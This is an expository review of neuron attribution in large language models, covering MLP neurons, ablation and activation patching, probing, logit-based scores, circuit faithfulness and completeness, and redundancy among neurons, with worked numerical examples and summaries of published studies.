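# Finding Sparse Salient Neurons in Large Language Models by Neuron Attribution

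## Neurons, attribution scores and sparsity

Neuron attribution is a technique from interpretability research, which studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. It gives every neuron in a language model an attribution score for how much the neuron contributes to one chosen behaviour, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". Large models have hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, too many to study them all. Researchers hope that a small group with the highest scores accounts for most of the behaviour, so that people could inspect those neurons, switch them off or strengthen them. High-scoring neurons may cause the behaviour, or they may merely fit the examples used for scoring. Telling the two apart requires careful definitions, because papers differ in what they count as a neuron, a contribution and a small group.

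### From a transformer layer to a single neuron

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. In each layer, an attention block first adds information from other positions, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block adds the result of processing each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

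Most recent models use a gated MLP block of a type that *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced. If x is the normalised residual stream vector that enters the block, then

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

y = W_down h

where y is the output that the block adds to the residual stream. The sign ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) acts on one coordinate at a time, and its value is close to z when z is large and close to zero when z is strongly negative.

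A neuron is one coordinate of h. For neuron number j the formulas become

h_j = SiLU(g_j · x) × (u_j · x)

y = h_1 d_1 + h_2 d_2 + … + h_n d_n

Here g_j and u_j are the j-th rows of W_gate and W_up, and d_j is the j-th column of W_down. Training fixes all three vectors, so only the activation h_j changes from token to token. The neuron affects the rest of the model only by adding h_j times d_j to the residual stream.

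Part of that effect is easy to calculate. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) multiplies such output vectors by the model's final matrix. Ignoring normalisation, a neuron directly changes the logit of a token w by h_j × (e_w · d_j), where e_w is w's row in the final matrix. This direct effect leaves out what later layers compute from the neuron's contribution, so a neuron in an early layer may matter a great deal even if its direct effect is close to zero.

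A neuron's activation alone is a poor guide to its importance. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, note that a gated neuron can have a strongly positive or a strongly negative activation, so the same neuron can add d_j in one context and subtract it in another. They also note that reversing the signs of both u_j and d_j does not change the model's behaviour. Similarly, doubling u_j and halving d_j doubles every activation of the neuron without changing the output. A neuron with an activation of 10 therefore does not necessarily contribute more than another with an activation of 1.

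Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, is a common test case in this field. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates and 14,336 neurons in each MLP block, which makes 458,752 neurons in all. Each neuron has a separate activation at every token position. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, count the same neuron at two positions as two units, while other studies count it once, so "200 neurons" can mean different things in different papers.

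### Why the activations count as neurons and the outputs do not

Both h and y are lists of numbers, but the word "neuron" is reserved for the coordinates of h because the architecture doesn't favour any particular set of coordinates for y or the residual stream. If we multiply every matrix that adds to the residual stream by a rotation, and build the reverse rotation into every matrix that takes its input from there, the two rotations cancel. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues observed that the model then behaves exactly as before, although each coordinate of the residual stream, and therefore of y, is now a mixture of the old ones.

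The same operation fails on h, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU, a simpler function than SiLU, shows this. It replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result therefore depends on the axes along which the function acts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such a set of axes a privileged basis and usually reserve the word "neuron" for its directions. But Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work on circuits treated the coordinates of y as the neurons when comparing neurons with other units of analysis.

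A privileged basis allows single coordinates to be meaningful on their own but does not guarantee that they are. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) says only that independently meaningful neurons are more likely in such a basis.

The contrast with the residual stream is also less sharp in practice than in theory. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated evidence that the stream's coordinates are not fully arbitrary, and tentatively attributed this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured how far the coordinates are from arbitrary. They matched each axis of one model with the best-correlated axis of another and tested the match on fresh sentences. The average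 correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference had the same direction in all 12 pairs of models, so it is real, but it is small enough that the rotation argument remains a good first approximation.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many researchers came to doubt that single neurons are useful units. Some neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues offered the superposition hypothesis as an explanation. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A model could therefore store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, spread over several neurons. The features would interfere with one another, but interference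 stays low as long as few features occur together. In their toy networks with five features and two dimensions, a network trained on features that were often present represented only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. If language models do the same on a large scale, a single neuron's score mixes the contributions of many features, and a single feature may not show up clearly in any one neuron's score.

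Researchers try to undo the mixing by training a separate network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of a finished model. From an activation vector v, the SAE computes a longer list of features, f = ReLU(W_enc(v − b_pre) + b_enc), and then an approximation of v, W_dec f + b_dec. Training favours accurate approximations in which few features are above zero at once. Researchers can then compute attribution scores for features instead of neurons. This requires extra training and leaves an error, the part of v that the features do not reproduce. The features are also not guaranteed to match units that the model itself computes with.

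Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested the last point on a small model trained on children's stories, in which exactly 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer are active at a time. The correct vectors were therefore known to be the output vectors of those neurons. An SAE with the same number of features and the same limit on active ones found vectors whose average cosine similarity to the correct ones was 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. The test covers one layer of a five-layer model and does not show that neurons are the better unit in ordinary models, which is still disputed.

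### What a score measures

An attribution score always refers to an output measure, a single number m that represents the behaviour. The most common measure is the logit difference. For the prompt "The parents", it is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a value of 2 means that the model gives "are" about 7.4 times the probability of "is". A neuron that raises both logits equally has no effect on the measure, which is usually what a study of grammatical number needs. However, this also means that the scores don't show how the model came to predict a verb.

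Methods calculate the score differently, but most compute or approximate the change in m when the neuron's activation is replaced with another value. This replacement is called ablation, and there are several candidates for the new value.

- **Zero ablation** sets h_j to 0.
- **Mean ablation** sets h_j to its average over a set of prompts.
- **Counterfactual ablation** sets h_j to its value on a counterfactual prompt, a minimally changed prompt with a different right answer. "The parent" would serve for "The parents". When the replacement comes from another prompt drawn at random, the usual name is resample ablation.

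The choice of ablation method can change the result considerably. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on plural subjects and 1 on singular ones, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit difference on a plural prompt. Zero ablation lowers the logit difference on that prompt by 2. Mean ablation over equal numbers of both prompts sets the activation to 2.5 and lowers the logit difference by 0.75. Counterfactual ablation sets the activation to 1 and lowers the logit difference by 1.5. If a second neuron had the same output vector but an activation of 4 on every prompt, zero ablation would lower the logit difference by 2, and the other two methods would leave it unchanged.

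Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across prompts and preserve whatever is constant. Zero ablation deletes both, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) stresses that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. Zeroing may put the later layers in a state that never occurs in normal operation, in which case some of the damage comes from the unusual input rather than the lost information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds another option, a constant fitted to harm the model as little as possible.

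Mean and resample ablation can also give different results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of inserting many different activations. Suppose a neuron has the value 0 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half, and the rest of the model passes on at most 1. Mean ablation inserts 1, all of which gets through. Resample ablation inserts 0 half of the time and 2 otherwise, so either 0 or 1 gets through, for an average of 0.5.

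### Circuits, masks and two ways of testing them

A set of high-scoring neurons is a candidate for a circuit: a small subset of the model's components, with the connections among them, that reproduces the behaviour. A convenient way to write down the selection is a mask, a list with one value z_j between 0 and 1 for every neuron. The model then runs with

z_j h_j + (1 − z_j) c_j

in place of h_j, where c_j is the ablation value. A neuron with z_j = 1 keeps its activation, and a neuron with z_j = 0 is ablated.

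Two measures have become common for judging a circuit C. In the version of Arora and colleagues they are

Faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Completeness(C) = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

M is the set of all candidate neurons. Each m is an average over prompts: m(M) from the intact model, m(∅) with all candidates ablated, m(C) with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(M∖C) with only the circuit ablated. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 4.0, which falls to 0.5 when all candidates are ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.3, its faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. If the model without the circuit gives 1.2, completeness is 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2. Lower completeness is better, despite the name, so an ideal circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0.

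The two numbers need not add up to 1. Korznikov and colleagues explain that faithfulness can even exceed 1 when the neurons outside the circuit suppress the behaviour on balance, because removing them then strengthens it. If only MLP neurons are candidates for the circuit, the attention blocks stay active in all four runs. A faithfulness of 1 then means that the circuit can perform the task without the other MLP neurons, but still with the attention blocks in place.

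In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ask similar questions, which they call sufficiency and necessity. They measure both with the KL divergence, which quantifies how much one next-token probability distribution differs from another. A group of neurons is sufficient if keeping only that group changes the model's distribution little, and necessary if removing it changes the distribution a lot.

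### An example with two neurons

A very small case shows why both tests are necessary. Let a model have two neurons with activations a and b, and let the output measure be

m = min(1, a + b)

On this prompt, a = 1 and b = 1. Their sum is 2, but the output cannot rise above 1, so either neuron alone produces the full output. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used a small two-input network with this kind of ceiling to expose weaknesses in attribution methods in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. With zero ablation, the possible circuits compare as follows.

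| Circuit | m with only the circuit kept | m with the circuit ablated | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a and b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful, and only the completeness test shows that the first two have missed something. In this example, two researchers could publish faithful circuits that share no neurons. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) formally defines circuit non-uniqueness as the situation where two distinct circuits both preserve the model's performance on the same task to within a small tolerance. Something similar occurs in Llama-3.1-8B, where Shilov and colleagues found six neurons that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them did almost no damage, but removing several at once could disrupt the prediction.

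### Three meanings of "sparse"

Papers on this subject often use the word "sparse", which can refer to the activations, the behaviour or the mask.

Activations are sparse when few neurons are active on a given token. The model of Korznikov and colleagues has sparse activations by design, with 40 active neurons out of 40,960 across the five layers. In a model with SiLU, activations are rarely exactly zero, so how sparse they are depends on the threshold chosen for counting a neuron as active.

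A behaviour is sparse when few neurons are needed to produce it. Korznikov and colleagues gave their model the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", which it continues with "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Keeping 11 neurons preserved 95% of that probability, and removing the same 11 left about 20% of it. (These percentages are direct ratios of the probabilities, with no baseline subtracted.) Of 15 further prompts, 14 reached 95% with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12. Each circuit was found and measured on the same single prompt, so these results do not yet show that a dozen neurons handle verbs of eating in general. The count also depends on the ablation method. Counterfactual ablation leaves in place the processing that the original and counterfactual prompts share, so the circuit has to supply only the difference between them, which may make a behaviour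 look sparse.

A mask is sparse when few of its entries stay at or near 1. Sparsity describes the result of a search, and it depends heavily on the choices of the person running it. For example, a search for the top 100 neurons returns 100 neurons, whatever the model does. In the two-neuron example, both neurons are active and increase the output, but a search for the smallest faithful mask will keep only one.

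## Evidence from observation: what neurons respond to and what they write

The way to find candidate neurons that takes the least compute is to run a model normally and record its activations. Researchers can compare a neuron's activations with some property of the text, or calculate how the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream changes the model's prediction. Neither approach requires changing activations or computing gradients through the model, so both can cover every neuron in a large model.

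### Ranking neurons with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from the activations of a finished model. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a word is a verb, the usual choice is logistic regression:

P(verb) = σ(b + w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + … + w_n a_n)

Here a_j is the activation of neuron j, and σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns the sum into a probability. Training sets the weights w_j and the constant b. A neuron with a large positive or negative weight moves the probe's prediction more per unit of activation, so the size of the weight can serve as the neuron's score. This works only if the activations are on a common scale, because halving all of a neuron's activations doubles the weight needed for the same prediction.

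Ordinary training gives almost every neuron some weight. To concentrate the weight on a few, researchers add penalties to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = −Σ log P(correct label) + λ_1 Σ |w_j| + λ_2 Σ w_j²

The term with λ_1 is the L1 penalty. It increases by the same amount for each unit of weight, however small the weight already is, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless using the neuron improves the fit by more than the penalty increases. The term with λ_2 is the L2 penalty. Its pull toward zero weakens as a weight shrinks, so it produces small weights but few zeros. The penalties also treat duplicate neurons differently. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on the pair. The L1 sum is 1 whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets half. The L2 sum of squares is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the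 L2 penalty is lower when the weight is split. With L1 alone, small random variations in the data can determine which of two similar neurons ends up on the list.

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, used both penalties together and called the method linguistic correlation analysis. They studied translation models and language models built from LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that preceded the transformer. They use "neuron" for any coordinate of a hidden vector, as do many studies in this tradition. Some coordinates had obvious themes. For example, the ten words that most activated one coordinate were nine month names and "presidential".

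The ranking was tested with a probe that predicted English parts of speech from the translation model. The full probe was 93.5% accurate. Accuracy was 69.8% when all but the top tenth of coordinates were set to zero, and 15.8% when only the bottom tenth were kept. A new probe trained on the top tenth alone reached 89.1%, but one trained on the bottom tenth still reached 80.6%, so the information was spread widely. For comparison, giving each word its most frequent tag, without any neural network, was 91.6% accurate.

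Later work found similar concentration in transformers. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, an early Google transformer that fills in missing words. A probe needed about 400 of BERT's 9,984 coordinates to tag parts of speech within half a percentage point of the accuracy of a probe that used all of them. Labelling each word's syntactic role, a harder task, took 1,500. To check whether probes were memorising words, the researchers also trained them on a control task in which every word type has a random label. Selectivity, the gap between real and control accuracy, rose from 14 to 32 points when the part-of-speech probe used only the selected coordinates, since a smaller probe has less room to memorise words.

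### Sparse probing

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* applied the idea to MLP neurons in the strict sense. A k-sparse probe may use at most k neurons, and varying k shows how concentrated a property is. Trying every set of k neurons is infeasible, so the method first keeps the neurons whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the property. It then trains a probe, drops the neurons with the smallest weights, retrains, and repeats until k remain. For small k, an exact algorithm can find the best set among the neurons that passed the first filter.

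The last step is to refit an ordinary probe on the selected neurons. Weights from a larger probe are unsuitable for judging a small set because training fitted them together with the weights of neurons that have since been removed. If an L1 penalty was used to select the neurons, it also shrank their weights.

The study covered more than 100 features, from parts of speech to programming languages and people's occupations. It used seven models from the open Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, the results were consistent with superposition. Three neurons were active on "social security" but also on many unrelated phrases, and only the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. In middle layers, some single neurons were active almost exclusively in one context, such as French text or Go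 code. Other properties were harder to localise; distinguishing true from false statements with 90% accuracy took about 1,024 neurons.

A neuron can be mislabeled even when its probe score is high. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. Yet titles made up less than half of the text that activated it, and the rest were section headings. Random tokens are the natural choice of negative examples, but they include so few headings that the probe's test could not expose the mistake.

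Even when a few selected neurons predict a behavior accurately, many others may predict it equally well. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined a claim that a few neurons can be used to detect when a model is making things up. Detection worked again across models and datasets. But in three settings with Google's Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had absolute correlations above 0.7 with other features, and resampling the data changed part of the selection. Probes can also select neurons by chance when neurons greatly outnumber examples.

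### Probe quality and unused information

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) raises two objections to ranking neurons with probes. The usual test trains a probe, ranks neurons by it, and then measures the same probe's accuracy on the top k neurons, so high accuracy may reflect a good probe rather than a good ranking. The second objection is that even a good ranking only locates information in the activations, and the model may not use that information.

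They tested the first objection by combining different probes with different rankings. Their main model was multilingual BERT, which has 768 coordinates per layer, and they examined 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. The first ranking came from a regularized linear probe, as in Dalvi and colleagues. The second came from a probe that models activations as bell-shaped and adds the most helpful coordinate at each step. The third, called Probeless, uses no probe and ranks coordinates by the difference between their average values for, say, masculine and feminine words. They then gave each probe all three rankings, in normal and reverse order, plus a random ranking.

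In a little over half of the combinations, one probe using a random or reversed ranking was more accurate than the other probe using its own best-first ranking. Comparing two published rankings by probe accuracy can therefore favour the worse one. The bell-curve probe did well partly by memorising words, as its low selectivity showed. The rankings still had some value, since the same probe usually did better with the best coordinates first than with a random order.

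For the second objection, they changed coordinates inside the model and let the remaining layers run. To turn a masculine word into a feminine one, they shifted each selected coordinate by

α_j × (average for feminine words − average for masculine words)

with a larger α_j for coordinates higher in the ranking. A successful edit keeps the word and changes only its gender. For number in Spanish at the last layer, the Probeless ranking achieved this for 40% of words with 80 coordinates. The bell-curve ranking achieved 16% with 140, although it was the best of the three at predicting attributes from small sets. The coordinates that are best for prediction are thus not necessarily the ones that the model uses.

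The size of that gap is less certain than its existence, because part of Probeless's lead comes from how the test works. Probeless ranks coordinates by the same differences in averages that determine the size of the edit, so it selects the coordinates that the edit moves furthest. The results also depend heavily on the type of edit. For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting 50 coordinates changed 49% of predictions, and 37% of all predictions were the right word with the wrong gender. Setting the same 50 coordinates to zero changed only 1% of predictions.

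### Detecting AI-written text with BERT

In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) tried to meet these objections by combining a sparse probe with patching. They asked which parts of BERT distinguish human-written from machine-written text. They recorded the hidden vector at BERT's summary token in all 12 layers, or 9,216 coordinates per text, using 7,500 texts for each of six text generators, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. These coordinates belong to the residual stream and are not MLP neurons.

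For each generator, they trained an L1 probe 15 times on different parts of the data. Between 45 and 62 coordinates appeared in at least 12 of the 15 selections. A new probe that used only these coordinates was 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for a probe on all 9,216. Sets of coordinates chosen without any text from one family of generators still gave 76% to 94% accuracy on that family.

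The patching experiment took the activations of a human-written text and replaced the selected coordinates, 53 to 92 per run, with values from an AI-written text of the same genre. This changed the full probe's classification to "AI" in 1.1% to 8.2% of cases, depending on the generator, compared with 0.1% to 0.8% for random sets of the same size. Replacing the selected coordinates with their averages had little effect on accuracy, which fell by at most 0.11 percentage points for five generators and by 1.06 points for the sixth, Cohere's Command model.

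Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the coordinates are causally relevant and that the signal is "easy to inject, hard to erase". The causal claim holds for their probe and not for BERT. They edited stored activations and passed them straight to the probe, so no later layer of BERT ever processed a changed value. The probe computes a weighted sum, and patching a set S changes that sum by exactly

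Σ w_i × (donor value − original value), added up over the coordinates i in S

The selection step had already picked coordinates that separate AI text from human text. Changing them from human values to AI values will tend to push any good linear classifier towards "AI", so a tenfold larger effect than random coordinates adds little evidence. BERT itself does not output whether a human or an AI wrote a text, so there is no such model behaviour for these coordinates to cause. The experiment shows that the information is highly redundant, since the probe worked almost as well without the coordinates that an independent procedure had ranked as most useful.

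*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing neurons associated with the doer of an action lowered performance by 9.4% in GPT-2 Small but only 0.8% in GPT-2 Medium. It zeroed them in a probe trained on top of the frozen model, so the figures describe how the probe uses the information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that removing the single direction a probe relies on does not remove what the probe detected, and recommends training a new probe on the altered activations before drawing conclusions about necessity.

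### Ranking neurons by what they write

A second family of methods scores neurons by their output rather than by what activates them. The simplest such score is a neuron's direct effect on the logit of the answer w, h_j × (e_w · d_j). This score is incomplete because a neuron that raises every logit equally does not change any probability.

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, therefore score a neuron by how much it raises the log probability of the answer:

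score = log p(w | x + v) − log p(w | x)

For an MLP neuron, v is h_j d_j and x is the residual stream just before the MLP block adds its output. To obtain p, the method multiplies the vector by the model's final matrix and applies softmax, as if no further layers followed. Writing out the softmax gives

score = e_w · v − log Σ_t p(t | x) exp(e_t · v)

where t runs over the whole vocabulary. The first term is the direct effect on the answer's logit. The second is a kind of average of what the neuron adds to all tokens, in which the tokens that are already likely count most.

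One of their examples has a vocabulary of four tokens. The vector x gives them logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the first token has a probability of 0.03. A neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 raises this to 0.20, which gives the neuron a score of about 1.8. A neuron that adds 6, 4, 4 and 4 has twice the direct effect on the first token but produces the same probabilities, and therefore gets the same score.

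They compared this score with seven others on GPT2-large and Llama-7B. The prompts were trivia questions whose answer was a language, capital, country, colour, number or month, and which the model already ranked among its ten likeliest tokens. For each prompt, every method chose ten MLP neurons. The test set these neurons' parameters to zero, ran the model again and measured the answer's probability, its log probability and its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the answer's rank). Lower values mean that the method found more important neurons. The results for Llama-7B were:

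| Score used to choose ten neurons | Mean reciprocal rank | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0.551 | 21.5% | −2.24 |
| Log-probability increase | 0.312 | 9.2% | −3.91 |
| Probability increase | 0.345 | 10.0% | −3.57 |
| Log probability from the neuron's output alone | 0.339 | 10.8% | −3.35 |
| Activation size × 1/rank of the answer in the output vector | 0.389 | 13.0% | −3.06 |
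| 1/rank of the answer in the output vector | 0.493 | 18.1% | −2.49 |
| Activation size × length of the output vector | 0.523 | 22.6% | −2.39 |
| Activation size | 0.529 | 22.9% | −2.35 |
| Length of the output vector | 0.549 | 21.3% | −2.25 |

The new score was best on all three measures. It was also best in GPT2-large, where the answer's probability fell from 7.1% to 3.4%. The larger difference is between scores that take the answer into account and scores that do not. Removing the ten most active neurons had almost no effect, and later comparisons confirm that activation size alone is a weak indicator of which neurons matter.

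The choice between probability and log probability affects which layers the selected neurons come from. As the residual stream builds up, the answer's log probability starts to rise early, while its probability stays low until near the end. In Llama-7B, scores based on the increase in probability therefore selected neurons only from layer 23 onwards, while log-probability scores selected them from layer 17 onwards.

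### Value neurons and query neurons

Any score of this kind misses neurons that affect the answer through later layers. Yu and Ananiadou use the term "value neurons" for neurons that directly promote the answer, and "query neurons" for the earlier neurons that activate them. One value neuron in GPT2-large promotes country names, including "Chile", "Nicaragua" and "Finland". The output vectors of query neurons rarely have such a clear theme.

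The method finds query neurons by measuring how much each earlier neuron contributes to a value neuron's input. If the value neuron's activation depends on k · x, where k is its input vector, then an earlier neuron q that adds h_q d_q to x contributes h_q × (k · d_q). This inner product is q's score. It measures only q's direct effect on the value neuron, not effects that pass through the layers in between.

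The main test used 200 value neurons inside attention heads (so "neuron" here covers more than MLP neurons) and looked for the shallow-layer MLP neurons that activate them, called query neurons. Zeroing the top 1,000 query neurons for each prompt lowered the answer's probability by 95% in both models, compared with about 1% for 1,000 random neurons. A ranking by direct output alone would have missed most of these query neurons, because they barely promote the answer themselves.

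In Llama-7B, the neurons identified for one prompt seldom recurred for another. Only one query neuron and 13 value neurons were in the top 300 for more than half of the questions about languages. If damage on this scale occurred because the 1,000 neurons were necessary for any text, the same ones should recur from prompt to prompt, so general damage is a less likely explanation. The low recurrence also means that the method found neurons for individual answers, with little overlap that could count as a set for "naming languages".

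### From candidates to causes

The strongest results in this section come from intervening on neurons rather than observing them. Yu and Ananiadou used a log-probability score to identify promising neurons, then showed their importance by zeroing them. They left the comparison with causal and gradient methods to future work.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used probes to find neurons for French text, and others for a person's gender, occupation and whether the person is alive. These candidates were of similar quality, but zeroing them had very different effects. Zeroing a single French neuron increased the prediction error on French text by 8% on average in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest. Zeroing the neurons for facts about people barely affected the model's ability to state those facts. The model may have worked out the facts elsewhere, with these neurons only responding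 to them, or other neurons may have compensated for the loss. Activations recorded during normal operation look the same in both cases, so observation can narrow hundreds of thousands of neurons to a short list of candidates but cannot establish which of them cause the behaviour.

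## Evidence from intervention: switching neurons off and swapping their values

To test whether a neuron causes a behaviour, researchers change its activation while the model runs and measure the effect on the output. They change nothing else, so any difference in the output comes from that neuron. The difference is harder to interpret than to measure, because it also depends on the replacement value and on what the other neurons do.

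### Activation patching step by step

The standard intervention is activation patching, which runs the model on one prompt while inserting activations recorded on another. For example, the model can run on "The parents" with activations recorded on the counterfactual "The parent", using the logit difference between "are" and "is" to measure the effect on the output.

1. Run the model on "The parents". The logit difference is 3.0, so the model strongly prefers "are".
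2. Run it on "The parent" and store the activation of every neuron at every token position. The logit difference is −2.0, so the model now prefers "is".
3. Run it on "The parents" again, but overwrite one neuron's activation at the noun with the stored value. All later layers work with the new value. The logit difference is 2.4.
4. Subtract the first result from the third. The neuron's effect is 2.4 − 3.0 = −0.6, or 12% of the gap of 5.0 between the two prompts.

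Both prompts need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one matches a position in the other. The later layers run again, so the measured effect includes everything they compute from the neuron's contribution. Patching can therefore detect the query neurons described in the previous section, which barely promote the answer directly.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, inserting the neuron's value from "The parents" into the run on "The parent" to see how much of the preference for "are" returns. This shows whether the neuron's normal value is enough to restore the behaviour, while the first direction shows whether the behaviour depends on that value.

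*Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to single neurons in GPT-2. Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of changing a prompt into two parts. The indirect effect is the change in the model's output when the prompt stays the same but the neuron takes the value it would have on the changed prompt. The direct effect is the change in output when the prompt changes but the neuron keeps its original value.

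### What each replacement value tests

Setting a neuron to zero tests for anything it contributes. Replacing its value with its mean tests for whatever varies across prompts, and replacing it with its value from a counterfactual prompt tests only for what differs between the two prompts. Mean and counterfactual replacement can therefore give the same neuron different scores. If the mean covers prompts about both people and objects, a neuron that distinguishes the two can score high under mean replacement. It should score low under counterfactual replacement between "The parents" and "The parent", because both refer to people.

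Zeroing sometimes has a specific effect. Shilov and colleagues found nine neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, spread over nine layers, that select "is" or "are" after "there". Given "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there", the intact model predicts "are" with a probability that rounds to 1.00. With the nine neurons set to zero, its top prediction is "is", at 0.65. General damage is an unlikely explanation, because the model still predicts a suitable verb and gets only its grammatical number wrong.

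In other cases, much of the damage may come from the unusual state that zeroing creates. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 90 and 110. Replacing it with its average of 100 changes it by at most 10, but zeroing changes it by at least 90. Normalisation can spread the disturbance, because the model divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its overall size before each block. If one very large contribution disappears, everything else in the normalised vector becomes larger.

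### The cost of testing every neuron

Each patched run gives the effect of one neuron at one token position. Patching every neuron at every position in Llama-3.1-8B takes 917,504 runs, even for a two-token prompt. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 70-billion-parameter model on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At a thousand runs per second, one such prompt would take about a month. Researchers can process runs in batches and reuse the results from layers before the patched neuron, but patching every neuron is still impractical for large models, so most studies first estimate the effects from gradients.

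Testing combinations of neurons takes far more computation than testing single neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, even without counting token positions separately. A group of n neurons has 2^n subsets, so testing every subset takes 64 runs per prompt for 6 neurons, about a million for 20, and more than 10^30 for 100. Most studies therefore test neurons one at a time, or remove a whole group at once.

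### Why removing one neuron at a time can mislead

In the two-neuron model from the first section, where m = min(1, a + b), removing either neuron alone doesn't change the output, but removing both eliminates it. A researcher who tested each neuron separately would conclude that neither matters.

Patching in the reverse direction gives the opposite result. Suppose both activations are 0 on the counterfactual prompt. Inserting a = 1 into that run raises the output from 0 to 1, so a alone restores the whole behaviour.

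Single ablations can also overstate a neuron's contribution. If the output is instead m = max(0, a + b − 1), the model needs both neurons. Zeroing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each appears responsible for all of it, and the two effects add up to twice the actual output.

Shilov and colleagues examined redundancy among the six neurons that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", zeroing all six changed the model's predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where 0 means no change. Zeroing six random neurons barely changed most predictions.

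They then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts. In each run, they zeroed the other MLP neurons in the six layers, except for four that matter on a large share of all text. Each of the six neurons is in a different layer, so these results identify them by layer number.

| Neurons kept, by layer | Mean KL divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
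| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

Keeping only the layer-14 neuron closes 86% of the gap between keeping none of the group and keeping all of it. But removing it from the full group makes almost no difference, because the neurons in layers 5 and 12 can largely replace it. Its measured contribution is 3.88 if it is the first neuron added and at most about 0.01 if it is the last.

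One way to get a single score is to average a neuron's contribution over all the orders in which the group could be assembled. This average, called the Shapley value in game theory, would give a and b in the two-neuron model 0.5 each. But calculating it exactly requires the results for all subsets, which is feasible for six neurons and impossible for thousands.

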